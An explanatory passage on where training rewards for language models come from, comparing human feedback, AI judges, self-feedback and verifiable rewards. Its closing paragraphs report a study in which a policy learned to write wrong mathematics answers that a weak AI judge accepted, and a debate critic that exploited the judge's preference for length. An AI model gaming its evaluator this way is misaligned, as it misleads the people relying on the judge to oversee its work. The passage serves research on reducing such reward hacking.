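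Published descriptions of leading models don't always make clear where the reward came from. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes post-training "aligned with Claude's constitution", the company's statement of principles for its models. That phrase doesn't show whether people, a separate judge or the model itself applied the principles. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, so people apparently still play some part.

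Adding AI labels to human ones doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. With human labels alone, the figure was 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses human labels to correct bias in AI labels, and finds that this works better than pooling the two.

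Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs, but people prefer it in only 55% of 500 similar pairs. If a developer combines the two sets of labels, the longer answer still wins about 69% of the time because the AI labels outnumber the human ones. The developer can instead use the 500 human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct all 10,000 AI labels for it.

### Choosing a reward for the task

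If a program can check the answers, RLVR is usually better than either human feedback or self-feedback. Self-feedback is more useful for questions that have definite answers but no answer key. A short training run with an agreement or confidence reward may be worthwhile for these questions if the model is already right fairly often and someone can label enough of them to decide when to stop. Human raters add little here unless they can solve the questions themselves.

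Human feedback is better for judging tone, tact and level of detail, because quality in these areas depends partly on what people prefer, which a model can only predict. Lee and colleagues say that human experts should remain the gold standard in areas such as medicine, law and employment, where a biased judge could do serious harm.

Harmlessness lies in between. People have to decide what counts as harmful, but a model can apply a written rule to thousands of answers more cheaply than people can. RLAIF's lead over RLHF on this task suggests that AI judges can do this well, although the judge in that experiment was much larger than the policy.

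#### When people can't judge the answers

People judge long or highly specialised answers less reliably. Checking a summary of a very long document may mean reading the whole document, and checking a coding agent's work may mean following hundreds of actions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that RLHF can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the raters would keep making the same mistakes.

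Kenton and colleagues studied a similar situation with a weak AI judge in place of people. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. With ordinary RLAIF, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept.

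The researchers then added a debate, in which the policy also played a critic that argued the answer was wrong before the judge gave its verdict. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer, while training with the correct answers (RLVR) reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR.

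In this setup, the model helps evaluate its own work, but a separate judge gives the verdict. The length of the critic's arguments had to be capped because the judge favoured long ones, and without a cap the critic won almost every debate by writing more and more. Evidence on whether debate helps human judges is mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite early experiments in which debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, and later work in which debates helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.
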